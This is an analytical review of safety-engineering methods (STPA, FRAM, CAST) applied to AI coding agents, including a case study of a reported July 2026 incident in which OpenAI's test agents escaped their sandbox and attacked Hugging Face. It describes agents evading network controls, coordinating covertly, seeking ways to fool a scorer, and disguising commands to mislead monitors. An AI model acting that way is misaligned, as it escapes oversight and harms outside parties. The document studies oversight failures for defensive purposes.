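**Correlated drift.** Over several months, staff grant exceptions to the access rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and leave the review procedure unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision is sensible, but they all weaken the controls because they respond to the same pressure to get work done. Suppose the developer, the reviewer and the monitor each independently miss 10 percent of dangerous changes. Then 1 dangerous change in 1,000 gets past all three. If each begins to miss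 20 percent, 8 in 1,000 get past, so doubling each miss rate makes the risk to the company eight times as high. The real increase could be larger, since people under the same pressure tend to overlook the same things.

This is Rasmussen's drift toward the boundary, except that agents can produce more code whenever the company buys more computing power, while reviewers can't read any faster.

**Model replacement.** When the company installs a new model, the agent's abilities and behavior change at once, while the monitors are still adjusted to the old one. Rismani and colleagues had already added this kind of scenario to STPA. In principle, it is the easiest of the four to prevent, because the company can prohibit internal use of a new model until someone has retested the monitors against it.

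A coding agent reads existing code before it writes more. As its own code, tests and documentation accumulate, it learns partly from its own work, and reviewers come to see that work as normal. If the agent regularly leaves out a certain security check, the omission could eventually look like company style. The Dutch benefits office created a similar feedback loop when it trained its risk models on its own list of suspects.

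**Reviews anchored by the agent's explanation.** When an agent submits an explanation with its code, a reviewer who reads the explanation before or alongside the code tends to check whether the code does what the explanation claims rather than whether it is safe. Carlucci and colleagues argue that careful reviewers do this too, so giving them more time wouldn't solve the problem. They have no measurements, but a company could collect some with little effort by planting known errors in a set of changes, hiding the explanation from half of the reviewers, and counting how many errors each half finds.

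The team discarded two other patterns. In one, information would leave the company as a side effect of normal work, which the team judged unrealistic under its assumed controls. The other turned out to be ordinary software maintenance.

FRAM's designers meant it for analysts who watch people at work. Carlucci and colleagues had only companies' accounts of how the work should go, which Hollnagel's school calls "work as imagined" to distinguish it from "work as done". The method also assumes that everyone involved is trying to do a good job. The patterns therefore don't cover an agent that deliberately works against its controls, which is the possibility that worries many AI safety researchers most.

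### Safety-II against Safety-III

FRAM is part of a view of safety that Hollnagel calls Safety-II, which Leveson thinks is badly mistaken. Hollnagel's "Safety-I" defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong, while Safety-II defines it as having as many things as possible go right. He argues that people never have quite enough time or information, so they constantly make approximate adjustments, which explain both why work usually succeeds and why it occasionally fails. He concludes that investigators should study everyday work as well as accidents, and that managers should see people as a source of flexibility.

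Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls Safety-II "a giant step backward". She objects that Safety-I is a straw man, because Hollnagel describes it as reactive, whereas engineers in aviation and defence have spent decades looking for hazards before they build anything. She also finds "goes right" too vague to design for, since a system can go wrong for its owner by earning less than hoped, without being unsafe. And she rejects the idea that success and failure have the same cause. A car's brakes work because their performance does not vary from what the designers required.

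Her alternative, Safety-III, is essentially STAMP plus System Safety, the older American practice that STAMP extends. She accepts that people will vary how they work, but wants the design to keep the system safe when they do.

Leveson's own table partly undermines her straw man charge. In it, she writes that safety engineering today explains accidents by linear chains of failure events. This is close to Hollnagel's description of Safety-I, in which failures and malfunctions cause accidents, and Leveson has spent much of her career trying to change this approach. She is more convincing when she denies that engineers merely react to accidents.

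She also doubts that FRAM is a method of analysis. She sees it as a way of writing down how a system works, much like SADT, a diagramming technique from the 1960s, and she knew of no method for analysing the finished diagram. Carlucci and colleagues partly answer her. They used the diagram to find a group whose rules affect every safeguard and a score that can arrive too late, both of which would worry engineers from any school of thought. But they relied on judgement to get from the diagram to the four patterns, and a language model suggested some of the candidates.

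All four patterns also end in hazards on the team's STPA list. The STPA scenarios already include people who trust the agent too much because it has done well so far, and people who get used to warning signs. FRAM adds an account of how several such changes could happen together. An experienced STPA analyst might have reached that account from the control structure, but this team, which worked on both analyses in parallel, presented it only under FRAM.

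For coding agents, Hollnagel's advice to study ordinary work is sound, because a company that has never had a serious accident still has thousands of code reviews to learn from. Leveson would be unlikely to object, since the SUBSAFE submarine programme she admires relies on regular audits and has no recent losses to investigate. They disagree about how far to rely on people's ability to adapt. Hollnagel, in a passage Leveson quotes, expects people to know what is coming and to compensate for it. Leveson answers that a pilot whose engines have all stopped may know exactly what is wrong and still be unable to do anything. Her argument is stronger here, because a safety team that learns about a harmful change 30 minutes later can't compensate by being flexible unless someone has already built a way to slow the agent or undo its work.

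### What developers have to disclose

Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of the hazards or patterns they identify occurs at a real company. They describe their results as one defensible application of each method, because other analysts would probably draw the boundaries and choose the controllers differently. Researchers can measure this variation in trials. They also do not rank the hazards, because only the developers have the data needed to estimate how likely and how severe each one is.

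A company could provide some of the missing information in a document, including who maintains the access rules and who can withdraw a model. To show whether controls still work after a year of use, it would have to report figures regularly, such as the share of agent activity it monitors, the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Because some of these figures could help an attacker, the team proposes that companies publish summaries and give the full data in confidence to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

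Current law covers only part of this. According to Carlucci and colleagues, California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Developers must also assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and summarise their assessments every quarter. A company could apparently do all of this without analysing its control structure or reporting how its reviewers are coping. Incident reports also arrive after the event, like the crash reports that American regulators receive about automated cars.

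The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to evaluate and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control. The code's definition, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, concerns people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The sources of risk it mentions include deception, self-replication and power-seeking, which are mostly properties of the model. A slow approval procedure could also leave people unable to shut a model down in time, but an assessor working from that list would have little reason to look for that problem. Carlucci and colleagues report that neither the code nor SB 53 defines loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight, and that AI regulation generally doesn't require the operational figures they want.

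*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out a research agenda that draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It calls for assessments of whether critical systems keep working despite human error, insider threats or failed components, and says assessors should also examine a company's processes and incentives. It notes that audits of organisational safety are uncommon in AI, and that AI developers do not yet widely use the structured risk analysis familiar from nuclear power and aviation. Its priorities also include ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and ways for outside authorities to learn about internal deployments that cross regulatory thresholds. The agenda is addressed to researchers and funders, so it places no duty on developers.

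An auditor with the full figures would provide the feedback that outsiders currently lack. Carlucci and colleagues don't specify what the auditor could do after finding, for example, that the time from alert to intervention had doubled. Unless the auditor can require the company to slow its agents down or hire more reviewers, or can alert a regulator with that power, the new control loop would measure problems without any means of correcting them.

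## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Carlucci and colleagues described a hypothetical case in which an AI developer stops its agents too late. A real case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack lasted three days, and OpenAI took another week to find out that its own agents had carried it out. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first known case in which an AI system acting outside its developer's intentions chose a target and carried out the entire attack.

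*Applications of CAST to Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, a 2025 presentation from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, proposed using CAST for AI incidents. The companies' reports on the Hugging Face attack don't follow that method, but an investigator can still use CAST's questions to analyze the reports.

### The test and the attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can break into software. Each task gives the agent a weakness in a program, which it must exploit to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work, to find out the most its models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal research model, trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, drove most of the attack. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available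 to customers.

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. Some reached the internet early on 8 July, and that day agents began leaving messages for one another. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research later examined the records at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July.

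The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions, most of which failed, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or datasets.

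The attack faded partly by accident, when many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but they don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

### The scoring check that did not exist

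OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues give a different account, based on the agents' messages and written reasoning. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, and they had read the paper describing ExploitGym. They concluded that the scorer would read their records and fail anyone who had obtained a flag some other way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool this scorer.

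As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. They wrongly assumed that the check existed, so in STAMP's terms they had a wrong process model, and it made them more dangerous. The rule against cheating affected their behaviour, but many responded by researching how to hide the cheating. Adding the check would probably not have prevented the attack, because the agents already believed it was there.

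The set of tasks was a better place to intervene. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Deleting all 198 could remove some that are very hard but possible, which are needed to measure the most capable models. OpenAI could instead let an agent report that a task looks impossible and end the run, without counting the report as a failure.

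### Limits that depended on isolation

The reports describe several constraints on the agents, and each had a different kind of enforcement:

| Constraint | Intended enforcement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents must not reach the internet unless their task allows it | Network controls outside each agent's environment | Agents found indirect routes through a shared service that the controls allowed them to use |
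| Agents must not communicate with other agents under test | A separate environment for each run | All of them could leave traces in the same shared service |
| Agents must use only the specified weakness | An instruction, with a warning that other methods would fail | Nothing checked the method |
| Agents must not damage outside systems | Isolation from those systems | The constraint lost its protection once agents reached the internet |

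Thompson Coburn (2026), an American law firm, concludes that an organisation can't count on an agent to observe limits unless operational guardrails impose them. The third row fits that conclusion. In the first row, however, OpenAI did have guardrails outside the model, as Doshi and colleagues recommend, and the agents got around them.

The second row is the most useful for a hazard analysis. OpenAI needed to supply agents with software packages without opening the internet to them, so it gave them a shared service and shared credentials. In May, agents built their first message board with the access they already had, without exploiting any vulnerability. An analyst drawing the control structure would have drawn an arrow from each agent to the shared service and another back. Even without knowing anything about hacking, the analyst could have asked from those arrows whether one agent could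 write something another could read.

Other protections were weaker because of the isolation. The filters were off, the agents had only light general instructions, and OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding rather than on research tests. These gaps are easier to accept if the agents can't get out. OpenAI relied on the isolation much as Uber's engineers and managers relied on the operator in Tempe.

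### Warnings from May onward

OpenAI received three warnings before the attack, and the alert that led it to its own agents came six days after the attack ended:

| Date | Who received the information | What they learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent was using a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no response |
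| 27 June | On-call responders | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using a message board and probing the research network | Advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders | Agents had gained administrator control of the shared service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the routes they had found |
| 19 July | Responders | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems | Stopped the ExploitGym runs and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

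Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warning signs. CAST also involves explaining why the decisions seemed reasonable. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice of 27 June, but the hacking alert probably looked like the test working normally, because ExploitGym is supposed to make agents hack and the responders had correctly traced the alert to it. Knowing the source may have reassured them, although it should have alarmed them.

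The responders' knowledge also didn't reach their leaders. OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the message board or understand why it mattered, although responders had connected one to ExploitGym eight days earlier. The leaders therefore treated the problem as a compromised piece of software, had it repaired and told its supplier about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight, agents reached the internet again by another route, and by that afternoon they were using a new message board.

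The rebuild erased the old messages but did not change the research model. OpenAI had trained that model while the earlier board and internet access were available, and had sometimes rewarded it for getting around obstacles in its environment. During one training run, such probing became more common and the improper communication between agents became more serious. In July, one part of OpenAI was closing routes while the effects of training pushed agents to look for new ones. A complete control structure would therefore include the training process as a controller of the agents.

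Counting from the agents' first internet access on 8 July, the feedback came too late to meet the delay condition *D* < *M* / *r*. The agents took about 76 hours to extract internal information from Hugging Face. OpenAI's next alert came after about 276 hours, and it concerned a separate set of actions inside OpenAI's own systems. If the count starts at the responders' alert of 27 June, however, OpenAI had two weeks before the extraction, and the decision about that alert mattered more than the speed of the sensors.

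Such a conclusion is easier to reach in hindsight, but most of it passes the test applied to Tempe because the alerts and the decisions date from before the attack. There were also more general warnings. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises about a loss of control at an AI developer. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. Predicting that the agents would choose Hugging Face would have been much harder, and no limit on outside access should depend on such a prediction.

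### Half the evidence at each company

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the same agents from the outside. The company used language models to sort its security alerts, and discovered the intrusion by connecting several alerts. It could see thousands of actions and infer that an automated system was behind them, but it could not tell which model was involved, who was running it or what it was for, so it reasonably treated the agents as a malicious attacker.

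Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, on its own computers. The filters delayed Hugging Face's investigation of agents for which OpenAI had switched off its own filters.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because its attacker had taken them. It had also found the address of OpenAI's shared service in its own investigation. The connection became clear only when the two companies compared their evidence.

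Such gaps are common when two controllers share responsibility for a process, because each can act sensibly on its assumptions about the other. ExploitGym's creators warned that some tasks were impossible, but OpenAI decided which tasks to run and how long to let agents try. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the supplier of the shared service had not designed it to keep users from communicating. OpenAI used it in an environment where preventing such communication was a safety constraint. The service could meet its supplier's specification for sharing packages without providing the isolation OpenAI needed.

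Tests that a developer shares with an outside evaluator have the same weakness. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has said incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security, were separate from the Hugging Face attack. Suppose a developer supplies a model with its filters off and a contractor supplies the test environment. The developer leaves the filters off because it expects the contractor to block the internet. The contractor permits some internet access because it expects the developer to watch what the model does. As a result, nobody enforces a limit on what the model can do online.

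A contract that only makes both parties "responsible for safety" would leave this gap open. The contract has to name who blocks outside access, who watches the run, who can stop it without asking the other party, and who warns a third party. Someone then has to test the combined arrangement, since neither party's own checks cover it.

### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 19 and 20 July and removed the shared service from the test environment. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model. In the longer term, it plans to restrict outgoing connections with two independent layers of network controls and to use its own models to look for weaknesses in them.

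Removing the service is a stronger repair than the one made on 5 and 6 July, which closed particular routes but left the agents connected to complicated software that had others. Removing the connection works even if nobody has found every flaw in the software, much as starting the water first protects the reactor from faults nobody has foreseen. The agents still need some software to do their work, so OpenAI now has to keep the service's replacement from giving them another route.

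OpenAI has also extended the monitoring of written reasoning to training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and to call them at any hour about the most severe alerts. If the people it calls can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. If so, an hour's delay would have left plenty of time to prevent the breach, provided the responders paused the run.

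The new rule improves on the practice in June because a run no longer continues by default while people are unsure. But the word "false" could allow the same mistake again. The alert of 27 June was accurate, and the responders could explain it. Someone under pressure to finish a test could treat an explained alert as a false one. The rule would be clearer if it required a pause whenever an agent crosses a boundary, whatever the explanation, and gave someone outside the test team the authority to restart the run. OpenAI plans to define who may pause activity and who may approve restarting it. Carlucci and colleagues had found no named controller for pausing a model in the documents they studied.

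Replaying the incident provided further evidence for the repairs. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents compromised its infrastructure less than one-hundredth as often when they had the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products. That reduction may not be enough with this many agents. If it had reduced the 700 attackers to 7, the attack might still have gone ahead, because a single agent found both the first working credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and the others built on its discoveries.

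Monitoring written reasoning also depends on models continuing to reveal their plans there. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. OpenAI's plan includes new training rewards that discourage misaligned behaviour. If those rewards are based on the reasoning itself, they could make monitoring it less effective.

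### When the controlled process looks for gaps

Using STAMP here may look naive, because it treats OpenAI's agents as a process to keep within limits. Leveson developed the model for aircraft, chemical plants and similar systems, where the physical process being controlled does not look for ways around its controls. OpenAI's agents examined their limits, shared what they learned and tried again after each repair.

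People in older systems look for gaps too, and STAMP has always covered people. Rasmussen's account of drift depends on workers who keep trying easier ways to do a job. The American fighter pilots, airline crews and plant managers in Leveson's cases all had goals of their own. The agents differed from people in how fast and persistently they searched for gaps, and in what they could do with the gaps they found.

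Security engineers have also adapted STPA to deliberate attacks, as STPA-Sec. The analyst keeps the same losses, hazards and constraints, since an overheated reactor does the same damage whether a sensor broke or somebody tampered with it. The main change is to the loss scenarios, where the analyst adds cases in which someone forges feedback, gives a command without authority or blocks a correct one. For an agent under test, "must not be able to reach outside systems" is a good constraint whether the agent is malicious, confused or merely determined to finish its task.

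This reply works well for choosing constraints and less well for judging whether they will hold. With ordinary equipment, an engineer can add a second barrier and expect both to fail together only rarely. Suppose, with invented figures, that two barriers separate 1,200 agents from the internet, and that each agent has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way through each barrier. If the agents can't communicate, a single agent has to find both ways through, and the chance that any of them does so is about 0.12 percent. If they share their discoveries, one agent can find the first and another the second. The chance is then

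(1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰)² ≈ 0.70² ≈ 0.49

or 49 percent, about 400 times as high. The constraint against communication was therefore protecting all the others. OpenAI writes that agents facing several independent controls must get past all of them simultaneously, but its own timeline contradicts this. The agents advanced step by step over several days and stored what they found. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used material left by earlier ones to regain administrator control.

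A searching process may also interfere with the measurements of its own behavior. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had made one command look like another. These were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements may be true if a log accurately recorded a command that did something other than what it appeared to do, but a monitor reading that log would still be misled. Feedback about an agent should therefore include measurements from systems the agent can't write to, such as a separate record of network traffic.

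STPA can include all these possibilities as scenarios, but it can't show that the list is complete, and agents that search will keep trying possibilities it omits. Barrett and colleagues had left several interacting agents out of their catalogue, and the attack gives some reason for that caution. The analysis also needs repeating when training produces a more capable model, which may get through barriers that the old one never did.

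### What investigators need

Ezell and colleagues proposed a framework for analysing agent incidents a year before this one. They divide causes into system factors, such as training and design choices; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools; and "cognitive errors", which are observable flaws in how an agent takes in information, interprets it, decides and acts. In this incident, the research model's training would be a system factor, the impossible tasks would be a contextual factor, and the agents' false assumption about the scorer would be a cognitive error of understanding.

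To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues say investigators need three kinds of data:

- Activity logs, including the agent's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, with times attached.
- System documentation and access, including records of changes to the model and a way to run the same version again.
- Information about tools, including what the agent did with each one, how it gained access, and what state the tool was in before and afterwards.

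They recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and keep them longer if an investigation is needed. Developers would leave sensitive data out of a basic incident report but make it available to investigators on request.

Over six days at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, and spoke with nine researchers. The transcripts didn't show when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. They couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, and OpenAI redacted some of the context about its training. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. They caught it making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

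OpenAI also limited the outside investigators' remit to the period from 26 June through 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and the planned repairs. The investigators could therefore study the agents in detail but not the people and procedures that were supposed to control them. Almost everything known about OpenAI's decisions of 27 June and 7 July comes from OpenAI itself.

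Ezell and colleagues' framework has a similar gap. Its categories describe the agent and its surroundings, so a responder's advice to let a run continue doesn't fit easily into any of them. To answer CAST's questions, investigators would also need the alerts, the names or roles of the people who received them, the reasons for each decision, and the approval for restarting the tests.

METR has called for independent investigations that go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's repairs address its causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence".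 Wijk and colleagues had neither, since OpenAI could redact non-public information. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They also acknowledge weighing the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

A legal duty to report incidents would remove some of that pressure. But according to Covino and colleagues, the attack probably falls below the reporting thresholds in the AI laws of California, Illinois and New York, and those laws require little more than a summary even when an incident must be reported. They want Congress to ask OpenAI what rules determine when staff must escalate an incident and warn the affected parties, and whether staff followed those rules in July.

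## Trials of STPA against older hazard analysis methods

None of the STPA studies described so far tested whether another method would have found the same problems. The main alternatives are fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP. In FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis), engineers list the ways each part could fail and how each failure would affect the system. In HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team goes through a plant section by section and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with quantities such as flow and temperature. For each resulting deviation, such as "no flow", the team asks what could cause it and what would follow. Primatech, a consultancy, says HAZOP is the most common method in the process industries.

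Most published comparisons favour STPA, but its developers took part in many of them.

### The aviation regulators' evaluation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored an evaluation of STPA by about 20 experts from its own offices, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the UN's aviation body ICAO, and NASA. More than 80 percent of them had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. They took a short course in the method and applied it to real aircraft systems that had already passed the standard safety assessment. A separate team collected records of what had gone wrong with those systems in service, and the experts saw the records only after finishing their analyses.

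The results appear in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). John Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and John Van Houdt was one of the project's FAA sponsors.

One of the systems shuts down an engine that is stuck at high thrust while the pilots are trying to stop on the runway. Shutting down an engine in the air is dangerous, so the experts asked what could make the system wrongly detect that the aircraft was on the ground with a stuck engine. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) lists three flaws that could shut down both engines. One requires two failures, and another requires one. The third requires none, because three working systems interact badly if the pilot moves the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions.

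Systems of this kind shut down both engines of an aircraft in 2016 and again in 2018, without causing an accident. In 2018 the aircraft landed and sat on the runway because the crew couldn't restart the engines. Mechanics found no failed component. vanHoudt and Thomas report that the flaws behind both events exactly matched the ones found with STPA.

An earlier analysis makes this more convincing. In 2014 Rolls-Royce applied STPA to an engine control system that had already been through design, review and two years of flight testing. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the analysis revealed a catastrophic scenario with a single cause, along with 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and led to several late design changes. It was a prediction, because the two shutdowns happened later, in other aircraft. Regulators had approved those aircraft's control systems, which had the same function, without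 an STPA.

The regulators' own analyses are weaker evidence. The regulators didn't know about the shutdowns, but the FAA report doesn't mention withholding that information from the people who chose the systems and taught the course. If those people knew, they could have led the regulators to the flaws without meaning to. The report also omits how many of the experts' other findings were trivial or wrong, so it's unclear how much work a manufacturer would have to do to find the important ones.

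The rest of the evaluation was largely a survey of the experts' opinions. vanHoudt and Thomas give these figures:

| Question | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would STPA catch the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice? | 69% | 6% | 25% |
| Does it add a capability for future technologies such as increasing autonomy? | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| Should safety assessment include STPA? | 87% | 0% | 13% |
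| Will it? | 75% | 12% | 13% |

These percentages fit a group of 16, in which case 11 people answered yes to the first question, one answered no and four didn't answer. The group had just spent the project learning STPA, partly from one of its developers, and nobody gave a similar group equal training in a rival method.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. In response, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and counter it within seconds, so it rated the danger below the two most severe categories.

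A bad sensor reading started both accidents, so an engineer using FMEA or a fault tree could have included it. The more serious mistake was the assumption about the pilots. In STPA, the pilots are controllers with their own process model, so the analyst has to ask what they would believe when the nose dropped and several alarms went off at once. The analyst then has good reason to question the assumption, but that doesn't guarantee anyone would have done so under the pressure of a real programme.

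The survey can't settle this because the experts answered after long discussions of what had gone wrong. The discussions overran and some people missed part of them, which may explain the missing answers. Thomas and Van Houdt add that regulators and industry groups had used STPA to identify the aircraft's weaknesses, sometimes before seeing the accident investigators' findings, but they don't describe how these groups worked. For a proper test, analysts who had never heard of MCAS would need to work from the documents Boeing had before the first crash, but it would be hard now to find aviation safety experts who don't know about it.

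### The fertiliser plant

Leveson considers a 2022 study by Faisal Jamal, Kamran Arif, Arooba Arooj and Thomas the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. The study covers the part of a fertiliser plant that removes carbon dioxide. Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP that produced 436 actions, many about alarms, interlocks and procedures. Independent reviewers checked the HAZOP for gaps. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP had not identified the need to cut off a supply of seal gas when another unit, the methanator, shut down.

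A second team, which knew nothing about the fire, then applied STPA to the same system. It could use only information from before the plant opened, though it could ask specific questions about the design. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves, but only the STPA team identified the causes of the fire and the corrections that the plant made afterwards. It also found conflicts between automatic and manual commands, missing feedback, and untested assumptions about the operators. The STPA team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time, so it may have used less than a quarter of the labour.

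The main weakness is the choice of a plant where HAZOP had already missed the cause of the fire, so the STPA team could only match or beat it on that point. As an invented example, suppose that a plant has 100 flaws and that each method independently has an 80 percent chance of finding each one. Engineers who use HAZOP will miss about 20. If one of those causes an accident and researchers then compare the methods on it, HAZOP has already failed, while STPA has an 80 percent chance of finding it. If the engineers had used STPA first, the same trial would have favoured HAZOP by the same margin.

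A trial like this can show that STPA finds something HAZOP missed, which is a good reason to add STPA. To show that STPA could replace HAZOP, researchers would also have to look for flaws that HAZOP finds and STPA misses. Jamal and colleagues compared the two sets of recommendations in full, and the list of extra STPA findings is better evidence than the fire. But one of STPA's developers helped write the comparison, and the extra findings fall mostly into categories that analysts look for when they follow STPA.

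Leveson complains that in many other comparisons of STPA with HAZOP, experts carry out the HAZOP and beginners carry out the STPA, often on a very simple system. That would tend to make STPA look worse than it is.

### Other comparisons

Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner of the University of Stuttgart avoided the problem of choosing a known accident. In a controlled experiment published in 2015, they had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that prevents collisions between aircraft. The students identified more software safety requirements with STPA, but it took them longer. The researchers found no significant difference in how easy the methods were to understand or use. This is useful evidence about beginners, although a longer list of requirements isn't necessarily better. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner worked outside MIT, but they had built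 their own software safety method on STPA, and Thomas joined them for a 2016 study of that method at BMW.

In a 2019 case study, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a car's collision avoidance system and concluded that the two methods gave similar results. A study of one small system can't show that the methods are equally good in general, but it counts against the idea that STPA always finds much more than FMEA.

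The nuclear industry has also tried STPA. EPRI, a research institute funded mainly by electricity companies, had experts apply STPA and several older techniques to a real plant design. By Leveson's account, an accident had already happened with that design, none of the analysts knew about it, and only those using STPA found the scenario behind it. This trial was fairer to the older methods than the one at the fertiliser plant because fresh teams applied every method. But it compared the methods on only one accident, and whoever chose the design may have known about that accident.

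Thomas and Van Houdt describe a similar trial in which separate teams of professionals applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to a cooling system. Again, only STPA identified the flaws behind real incidents. According to MIT's summary of a 2021 study that Thomas co-wrote, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also used STPA to find control-system flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. The staff saw STPA as a complement to the commission's existing work.

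The choice of scoring system can matter as much as the choice of accident. In a 2017 study, separate expert teams analysed an unmanned aircraft that detects and avoids other aircraft. One used STPA and the other used functional hazard analysis, the standard method of asking what happens if each function of an aircraft goes wrong. The standard method covered none of five types of poor coordination, which contained about 45 percent of the known hazardous scenarios. It also missed 55 percent of the scenarios in the other four types. Overall, then, it missed about

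0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.75

or 75 percent. But Kip Johnson, who did this work at MIT, had extended STPA to deal specifically with coordination. The list of "known" scenarios therefore depended heavily on what STPA had found, and a hazard that only the standard method could find might not have been on it.

Thomas and Van Houdt also list 60 evaluations and uses of STPA in aviation, nearly all favourable. L3Harris, for example, reported that STPA identified relevant hazards six times as fast as standard techniques. Most entries cite presentations at STAMP workshops, and a company that tried STPA and gave up has little reason to present there. The list is good evidence that aircraft companies find STPA useful, but it can't show how often companies try it and are disappointed.

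### How well people carry it out

The regulators found serious flaws after a short course, yet Thomas and Van Houdt say that STPA teams typically need an experienced facilitator, a role that usually takes years of practice on large projects. Both can be true if a good facilitator guided the regulators. The trials would then measure what beginners can do with expert help, and most organisations would have to find that help before they could expect similar results.

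SAE International published J3307, a standard for STPA, in March 2025. It defines what an analysis must include to be a compliant STPA, so a government or manufacturer can cite it in a contract. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit that used the standard to assess a government-funded analysis of an important information system. The project had a talented team and had run for several years, but it was not producing the results its sponsors expected.

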